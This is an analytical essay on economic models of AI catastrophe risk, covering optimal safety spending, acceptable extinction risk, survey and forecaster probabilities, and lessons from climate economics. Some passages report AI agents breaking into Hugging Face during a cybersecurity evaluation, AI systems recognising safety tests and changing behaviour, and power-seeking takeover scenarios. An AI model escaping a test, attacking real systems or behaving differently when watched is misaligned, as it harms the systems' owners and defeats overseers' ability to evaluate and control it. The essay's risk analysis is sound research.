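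His second model avoids them by asking how large a one-time risk society should accept in order to adopt AI:

| Elasticity | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's formula, with an elasticity of 2, a future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption. Growth of 10% a year raises that to 341.7, and a chance of extinction above 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, outweighs the gain. Even infinite consumption raises the value only to 350, because extra consumption is worth very little to people who are rich. Halving the death rate, along with faster growth, raises it to 458, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

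Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering only people alive now. Many of them will die of diseases that a successful AI might cure, so even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Both analyses treat extinction as many individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view that would justify more caution.

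### A hidden input in the scenarios of Growiec and Prettner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow the catastrophe to come later. They use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over the main decisions ($p_2$), that its goals conflict with human welfare ($p_3$), and that goals which suit people at first go wrong later and cannot be corrected ($p_4$). The total probability of doom is

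$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. Values of 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% give almost the same total, but they assume that such AI is certain to arrive. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the separate probabilities, and they present their own values only as illustrations.

For the other inputs, they calculate results for a grid of four elasticities, five growth rates and four discount rates, again without using probability distributions. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty is acceptable at an elasticity of 0.7. The largest acceptable risk falls to 45% at an elasticity of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2.

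The figure for an elasticity of 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, although Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth. Most of the gap comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the welfare from being alive to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at an elasticity of 1.5 and 47,000 years at an elasticity of 2, compared with six years in Jones's model.

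At an elasticity of 1.5, using Jones's subsistence level in their formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The grid does not show this because it holds the subsistence level fixed.

Their case for spending on safety is less sensitive to it. At an elasticity of 1, with the same growth and discount rates, people would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, they would still give up about 80%. That figure depends on consumption growing by 30% a year forever, which makes the future extremely valuable.

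### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was roughly 0.3%.

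This argument places no value on future generations. Jones credits Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley with the same observation that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent catastrophes even if only people alive today count. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so how much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

In Jones's model, society spends a share $s$ of GDP every year for $T$ years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. With different letters from his, the probability of extinction is

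$$p(s)=p_0\left[1-m+m(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk with no spending, $m$ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of this removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. At his baseline values, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

The best $s$ is the one at which another dollar of spending costs as much welfare as it saves:

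$$u'(1-s)=-p'(s)\,\beta V$$

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption when income is 1. On the right, $-p'(s)$ is the reduction in risk from a little more spending, $V$ is the value of remaining life, and $\beta$ discounts it over $T$ years. If the first dollar of spending provides less expected benefit than consuming it would, the best choice is to spend nothing.

With every input at its baseline and an elasticity of 2, the result is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this changes when Jones varies one input at a time, and gives the range he later uses for random draws.

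| Input | Baseline | Range for draws | Spending at a lower value | Spending at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, $p_0$ | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Removable share, $m$ | 0.5 | 0–1 | 5.9% (at 0.2) | 20.8% (at 0.8) |
| Effectiveness, $\xi$ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 | 7.2% (at 0.2) | 12.5% (at 0.8) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
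| Years until the risk is realised, $T$ | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

### Why ten million draws gave a lower answer

Jones then drew all five inputs 10 million times from uniform distributions, which make every value in a range equally likely, and solved for the best level of spending in each draw. The average was 8.1% of GDP, about half the baseline answer. The best level was zero in 33% of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. When he extended the range for extinction risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

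In PAGE09, by contrast, random draws doubled the carbon cost compared with a single run at mean inputs. One reason for the difference is that Hope averaged damage, which rises ever faster with its inputs, whereas Jones averaged optimal spending, which rises ever more slowly. In Jones's model, raising the extinction risk from zero to 1% adds 15.8 points to optimal spending, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 7.4. The increase slows because each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, and giving it up hurts more as consumption shrinks.

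Uncertainty about effectiveness lowers average spending in another way. Spending is lower at both ends of the table because there is less reason to spend money when it achieves little, and society needs to spend less when it achieves a lot.

The inputs also multiply one another. The removable risk, $p_0$ times $m$, averages 0.5% across the draws, the same as at baseline, but is below 0.5% in 60% of them. A minority of larger values keeps the average up but adds relatively little spending.

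The other reason is that Jones solved each draw separately, as if the planner already knew every input. Suppose the extinction risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, with everything else at baseline. Solved separately, the two cases give optimal spending of zero and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. Because the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, a planner who must act before learning the truth uses the expected risk of 1% and spends 15.8%. Jones does not make this comparison, but the numbers are in his table.

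The benefit is also proportional to the removable share and the value of life. As long as the inputs are independent, uncertainty about these three does not change the choice of a planner who must act before it is resolved. Uncertainty about effectiveness and timing does, because both appear in the exponent. Solving Jones's equation once, for a planner who faces all five distributions together, gives spending of about 10.6% of GDP.

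About five percentage points of the fall from 15.8% to 8.1% therefore come from real uncertainty about how well and how soon the spending works. The other two and a half come from averaging the spending of planners who each know the truth. Gilson (2026) nevertheless reports the 8% average as "optimal spending" in an article from Stanford's business school.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

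All these percentages come from Jones's equation as it stands, but the equation seems to contain an error in its units. The baseline plan costs 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP. It lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a remaining life, after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, and consumption equals GDP in this part of the model. The 0.33-percentage-point cut in risk is therefore worth about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of the plan's cost.

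The equation measures the benefit in years of consumption but appears to count only one year of lost consumption instead of ten. Jones's August 2025 slides contain the same problem in a simpler form. In them, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a reduction worth only 0.3 years' GDP at his value of life.

Multiplying the cost by ten changes the best level of spending as much as dividing the risk by ten. The best level is then zero at a 1% risk, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. It rises to 8.3% at a 5% risk and to the original 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If risks of that size are realistic, his case for very large spending still holds after the correction, but a 1% risk is no longer enough to justify it, at least under his baseline assumption about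 effectiveness.

The correction also reverses the effect of sampling. The single run now gives zero, and spending can't be negative, so any draw that justifies some spending raises the average. For example, in a draw with a 2% risk where spending a year's GDP would remove 90% of the removable part, the best spending is about 4% of GDP. Random draws can therefore move the average plan up or down in this model, depending on the baseline. A planner who had to act before learning the inputs would still spend nothing with Jones's original ranges.

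### Ranges, independence and worst cases

Jones deliberately chose a conservative main range for extinction risk. It gives no probability to values above 2%, although both survey medians are higher. The ranges for removable share and effectiveness cover almost every logically possible value, which honestly reflects how little is known about them. But the average effectiveness is still near one half, a figure that no data support.

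Under the baseline, spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade removes about 7% of the removable risk, or 0.03 percentage points. For the United States, that spending would total over $3 trillion. If the first few billion dollars of safety research reduce risk much more than later spending does, a small budget could be worthwhile even where this formula gives a budget of zero.

In the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions Jones's assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk. In a rough calculation early in the paper, Jones assumes that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its level. According to the slides, this implies spending about $1,000 per person, whereas the full model recommends about $14,000. In the full model, 1% more spending reduces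 the risk by 0.275% at the baseline, 27 times as much.

Jones also draws the inputs independently and does not discuss correlations. If AI turns out to be dangerous because it is hard to control, a high risk will tend to come with a small share of it that can be removed. The expected removable risk is 0.5% with independent draws, but it would be 0.33% if the two inputs moved in exactly opposite directions across his ranges and 0.67% if they rose together. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones says that the possible benefits and dangers of AI are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten human survival.

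Lashkari suggests that the planner might be averse to ambiguity and prepare for the worst plausible probability. If only the extinction risk were uncertain, a planner using Jones's range would assume a 2% risk and, by Jones's equation, spend 23.2% of GDP. But Jones's range for the effectiveness of spending starts at zero, meaning the money might achieve nothing, so a planner who prepares only for the worst case would spend nothing.

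Lashkari also objects to the structure of the model. Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. His planner makes one decision and never learns, although society will discover more about the danger as it adopts the technology. The model leaves out catastrophes that do not kill people, such as an extreme concentration of power. Lashkari still calls the paper "admirably bold" and argues that economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data.

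### Bounds instead of distributions

Some models from 2026 do draw their inputs at random. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws six inputs independently and ranks them with Sobol's method, but it studies whether AI progress will become self-accelerating and does not model a catastrophe.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) takes its inputs from four language models, each prompted for three assessments. The twelve sets of inputs imply a probability of between 0.10% and 1.33% for a loss that many firms suffer together. Like the range of published estimates of the cost of carbon, this range shows only how much the answers differ, and twelve answers from four models are far from independent.

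In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. The least certain input is the productivity of safety research. Gan asks how low it could be before the promises became impossible to keep, rather than giving it a probability distribution.

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months. Without any safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the central estimate of productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. If productivity is less than 57% of the central estimate, 30 months are not enough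 and no policy can keep both promises.

That minimum leaves no computing power for development. A workable plan, with a year of safety research before development resumes, needs at least 69% of the central estimate. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) likewise seeks a rule that works without a full set of probabilities. It proposes a limit on the pace of development that adapts over time and works regardless of how a company learns about the technology's dangers.

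Gan's method avoids an arbitrary distribution, but its lower bound on productivity is still a judgement. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, the method could not guarantee a ceiling on risk below the final system's unprotected risk. The central estimate is also a judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supposes that strict outside assessment of safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and calculates the productivity this requires. In the resulting scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk.

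*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also uses the 40% figure, separately lists its targets, its assumptions and the numbers that come from fitting the model. It describes the result as an illustrative scenario. Such labels make it easier to see that a precise output may depend on a single opinion.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) tests how much that opinion matters by varying the assumed effect of a pause. The fitted productivity ranges from 0.060 to 0.117 per month, compared with Gan's central estimate of 0.086. The lowest value is about 70% of that estimate, just above the 69% that the workable plan requires.

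## Where probabilities of AI catastrophe come from

Jones assumed a 1% risk of extinction, and Gan's full-speed scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Economists who don't want to choose a probability themselves can take one from a survey of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament or a prominent researcher's public statement. These estimates differ by factors of hundreds, partly because they concern different events. Extinction means that everyone or nearly everyone dies. In a takeover, AI systems hold power that people cannot take back, though people might survive. Forecasters also use "catastrophe" to mean the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

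### What AI researchers answered

The 5% and 10% medians that Jones cites match those in the largest survey of the field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and gave each respondent one of three wordings:

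| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three wordings combine extinction with takeover, so nobody can extract a probability of extinction alone from the answers.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot logically be higher than the first. Yet the mean for the second is 3.2 percentage points higher, about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years hardly changed the answers. Either respondents expected most of the danger within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

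The researchers' timelines also depended on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The most extreme wording effect comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied a forecasting tournament. When asked for a percentage, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and completed the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite this study as a warning about their own results, though they expect researchers to be less suggestible.

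Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a close variant of the first question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried. Learning about the subject may increase concern, or worried people may be more likely to study it, so this finding does not show whose estimate is better.

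The 2023 answers are three years old. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Forecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions) and 80 specialists in various risks. Participants first made their own forecasts, then debated within their group, and finally joined mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that uses their forecasts.

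The institute kept catastrophe and extinction apart. Hadshar gives these medians for the superforecasters and for about 30 specialists in AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
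| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A modeller who treats the experts' 12% as a probability of extinction would therefore overstate it by a factor of four.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. The people most worried about AI gave unusually high long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback was remote. But someone who thinks only future systems will be dangerous would make similar forecasts.

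In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the tournament organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The five AI experts who did this best gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because superforecasters form a small social circle and participants could predict what others believed without knowing whether it was true.

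The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, the median estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. Even the 10% is below the 12% from 2022, but the two groups have different members, so the comparison does not show that experts have become less worried.

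*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which a modeller would miss by drawing only from the experts' central estimates.

### Public statements in 2026

Some researchers at AI companies give much higher figures for much shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%. He considers the current risk low, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes his estimate as applying to a future without proper safeguards.

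Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is concerned with a different event, an AI takeover. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk" of one "within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and nobody can stop them. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but the definition doesn't require deaths.

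Christiano gave more precise estimates in an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He says the risk of takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he puts the risk near 50% over three years if companies take no proactive steps. These estimates rest on different assumptions about what companies will do, so a modeller can't join them into a single curve.

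Hubinger and Christiano know the technology far better than most survey respondents do. But they are only two people, and journalists are more likely to report the views of researchers who fear a catastrophe than of those who don't.

### Converting a total into a yearly hazard

Some economic models, such as Jones's first one, need a risk per year instead of a total. If the yearly risk $h$ is constant, a total probability $P$ over $n$ years gives

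$$h=1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

For a 10% chance over ten years, $h$ is 1 − 0.9^0.1, or 1.05%. Hubinger's estimate thus implies at least the 1% a year that Jones assumed there. The same conversion for the other sources gives:

| Source | Event | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
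| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of people | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | 10% | 1.05% |
| Christiano | Takeover | 1 year | 10% | 10% |

Hubinger's total is 26 times the superforecasters', but his yearly risk is about 215 times theirs.

The constant rate is a convenient simplification that doesn't match the forecasts. The AI experts' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.0025% until 2030, 0.054% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.039% from 2050 to 2100. A constant 0.04% would overstate the risk before 2030 about sixteenfold. The 2026 panel's forecasts under rapid progress instead imply a yearly risk of catastrophe that falls from about 0.2% before 2050 to 0.1% afterwards.

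Extending a yearly risk beyond the original horizon is even worse. At Hubinger's rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be 65%. But suppose someone sees a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a yearly extinction risk of 6.7% if it is and none if it isn't. Her risk over ten years is 10%, about the same as at Hubinger's rate, but her risk over a century cannot exceed 20%. Each year of survival makes it more likely that AI is safe, so her yearly risk falls over time.

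### When a few answers set the mean

In the survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the first question was more than three times the median. The gap was even larger in the tournament. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted all the participants' forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks and summarised them in three ways. The right-hand column converts his results back into totals:

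| Summary | Yearly risk | Equivalent total, 2023–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |

The highest answer was 3.19% a year, equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100. That answer, one of 156, accounts for about a sixth of the mean. If it had been 1% a year, the mean would have been 12% lower and the median would have been the same.

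The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together instead of adding them, has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of zero would make it zero. Grilo left the seven zeros out of all three summaries because he thinks nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive.

The choice between the median and the mean matters for Jones's model because his main range for extinction risk, 0 to 2%, contains the total based on the median but not the one based on the mean. Since the benefit of safety spending is proportional to the risk, a planner who finds every forecaster equally credible should use the mean. Equal credibility is a strong assumption when one person's answer affects the mean so much.

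### Records on short-run questions

Forecasters who predict AI progress well might also be better judges of its dangers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts from the 2022 tournament on the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

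The results of the four tests are far from independent, because they all reflect faster AI progress than expected. Multiplying the experts' advantage on each test would make their forecasts about 65 times better supported, but this would overstate the evidence. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

Faster AI progress would not settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement is about how dangerous such AI would be, and a record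 of predicting test scores is little evidence of who is right about that.

AI researchers also underestimated progress. In 2023 the survey's respondents expected it to take 22 years for AI to have a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, by November 2026, Christiano was pointing to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. This is a good reason to distrust the survey's timelines, and therefore any estimate of yearly risk based on them.

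### Incidents and safety tests

Events can change these estimates more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In Toronto, Christiano discussed the break-in, and *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that recent months looked like what we might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen".

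How much an incident should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the incident is if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. If that ratio is three to one, the incident raises the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 43% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.36%. Raising the sceptics' estimate to 20% would take a ratio of about 200 to one. Nobody has measured such ratios, because that would require a record of worlds where catastrophe occurred. The break-in shows that agents can escape a test and attack real systems. It provides much less evidence on whether AI systems could defeat a government that was trying to stop them.

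The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI causes a larger incident, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%. Since both groups already expect such an event, it may not show which of them is right about extinction either.

Another reason good results in safety tests are weak evidence is that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano explains in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a safe system always passes and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers a 5% estimate of danger only to 4.5%, while a failure raises it to 100%.

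The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 66% chance of going four years without a catastrophe, and past systems were less capable than the ones people fear.

### Splitting catastrophe into steps

A forecaster can also estimate the stages that lead to a catastrophe and multiply them, as Growiec and Prettner do. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position. Hadshar lists his probabilities for the period to 2070, each of which assumes that the steps before it have happened:

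| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that seek power but look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |

The product is 13.5%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every step raises it to 25%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6%, so modest errors in the same direction produce a fourfold range of results.

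The advantage of this method is that each step can be revised separately as evidence comes in. If the systems in the first step are certain to arrive, the probability of $1 trillion of damage rises to 21%. Break-ins and other misbehaviour by AI agents are evidence about the third and fourth steps. But $1 trillion of damage is far from extinction or a permanent takeover. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe is 5%, which implies about a 37% chance that damage on that scale leads to one, and no past event provides a check on that figure.

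## Which climate practices and criticisms apply to AI catastrophe models

Some people doubt that a useful model of AI catastrophe is possible, because there is no past event to check such figures against. In 2023 the American economist Tyler Cowen said that climate researchers had models anyone could inspect and test against data, but that two decades of debate about AI and extinction had not produced "a single model". A commenter on the forum post that quotes him, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, replied that any such model would be a "pretense of knowledge".

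Jones, Gan, and Growiec and Prettner have since met half of Cowen's demand by writing down assumptions that other people can criticize, but nobody has tested their results against data. Cowen also gave climate models too much credit. Scientists can test the physical part of these models against past temperatures, but the economic part has done much worse in such tests. Schötz and co-authors found that annual mean temperature did not help predict economic growth.

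The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues in *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* that climate research became a tool for a preset policy agenda and that AI research could go the same way. Its example is a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT of how to regulate risky technologies. The model uses the Ramsey growth framework, which also underlies the social cost of carbon. The institute considers that framework scientifically shaky.

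The warning is partly justified, since successive US governments altered the official cost of carbon by changing the discount rate. It applies more to Growiec and Prettner's model, which requires assumptions about growth and discounting over the whole future, than to Jones's simplest calculation, which requires only the value that US agencies already put on a statistical life.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, instead defended cost-benefit analysis in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury). He concedes that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from long records, the way insurers estimate the chance of a house fire (about 1 in 300 a year). But he argues that without cost-benefit analysis, society would have no disciplined way to weigh the loss.

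Bauer and Wagner, two of the climate economists who modelled carbon as a risky asset, draw a narrower parallel between AI and the green transition in *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition* (2026). They compare the upfront investment, the lost jobs and the rivalry between the United States and China, but do not extend their insurance argument for early emission cuts to AI.

### Practices worth copying

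AI modellers should publish full distributions and the share of the mean that comes from the tail, as Hope did. In PAGE09, the most expensive 1% of runs account for about a fifth of the mean carbon cost. If we multiply extinction risk in Jones's model by the share of it that spending could remove, using his ranges for both, the top 1% of draws contribute just under 4% of the mean. His distributions have almost no tail because he caps the risk at 2%. Among the forecasters whose answers Grilo summarised, one person accounted for about a sixth of the mean.

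Setting several inputs to extreme percentiles at once also requires care. The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), which it calls an integrated assessment model for AI automation. Users can set its inputs to their medians or to their 5th or 95th percentiles. If two inputs are independent, the chance that both exceed their 95th percentiles is only 1 in 400, so a run with many inputs at that level is far more extreme than a 95th-percentile forecast.

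Ranking the inputs by how much they contribute to the uncertainty is also useful, but less so than in climate economics, because the ranges for AI are mostly arbitrary. In Jones's model, the benefit of removing all the removable risk is proportional to the extinction risk, the removable share and the value of life. With his ranges, Sobol's method attributes 36% of the variance in that benefit to the extinction risk, 36% to the removable share, 9% to the value of life and the rest to interactions. Jones also tried a range of 0 to 10% for extinction risk instead of 0 to 2%. That multiplies the average benefit by five but leaves these percentages unchanged, because the spread grows in proportion to the mean.

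A better question is which inputs change a model's recommendation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares two sources of computing power for extra safety research at an AI company, its customers and its work on more capable models. Taking the computing power from customers gives up less value if they would receive more than 63.5% of the company's total once development is complete. Lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% does not change that threshold, so within this model, people who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

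Running several models with common inputs would be cheap and would settle some disagreements quickly. At an elasticity of 2, Jones accepts a risk of extinction thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner do, mostly because they value being alive so differently. A shared value of life would have shown this at once. *GATE* could supply another shared input. It has separate modules for AI development, automation and the wider economy, so its growth paths could feed several catastrophe models. (Epoch AI warns that they may be too low, because *GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research in general.)

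The most important input, the effect of safety work, would be much harder to share. Jones measures safety work as a share of GDP, whereas Gan measures it as a share of one company's computing power, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The models also concern different events, extinction in Jones's and a permanent loss of human control in Gan's.

The case for keeping ethical choices visible is even stronger for AI than for climate. Jones reports separate results for a planner who cares only about people alive today and for one who also values a future generation as large as the present one. At his baseline, the first planner spends 15.8% of GDP a year and the second spends 29.5%. If the equation includes all ten years of spending, as it apparently should, the first spends nothing and the second spends about 5%. Mixing the two views in random draws would hide that this ethical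 choice decides whether to spend anything.

Modellers should also make the planner choose before the uncertainty is resolved. Gan's rules meet this requirement, but Jones's average of about 8% of GDP does not. In the companion paper on computing power, a planner who commits to a fixed rule does nearly as well as one who knows the truth in advance, unless safety research also speeds up the development of more capable AI.

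### Criticisms that carry over

The objection to invented functional forms applies with full force. In climate models, the main target is the damage function. Its counterpart in AI models is the link between safety spending and risk, and the evidence for that link is weaker still. At Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk. Suppose $g$ is the amount spent, in years of GDP. His curve is $1-0.5^g$, but $\sqrt g/(1+\sqrt g)$ and $g^2/(1+g^2)$ also give one half when $g$ is 1. They give very different results for a budget of 1% of GDP a year for ten years:

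| Link between spending and risk | Removable risk eliminated | Benefit, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Early spending works best, $\sqrt g/(1+\sqrt g)$ | 24% | 14% |
| Jones's curve, $1-0.5^g$ | 7% | 4% |
| Slow start, $g^2/(1+g^2)$ | 1% | 0.6% |

(The benefits use his baseline of a 1% extinction risk, half of it removable, and a remaining life worth 120 years of consumption.)

The budget costs 10% of one year's GDP in total, so it is worthwhile under the first curve and wasteful under the other two. We cannot determine from any data which curve is closest to the truth.

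Even the direction of an AI policy's effect can be uncertain. Cutting emissions reduces warming under any damage function, but slowing AI development can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing, because people are then exposed to each dangerous generation of AI for longer. Gan tests a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, which delays the final AI system by a year. If the safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

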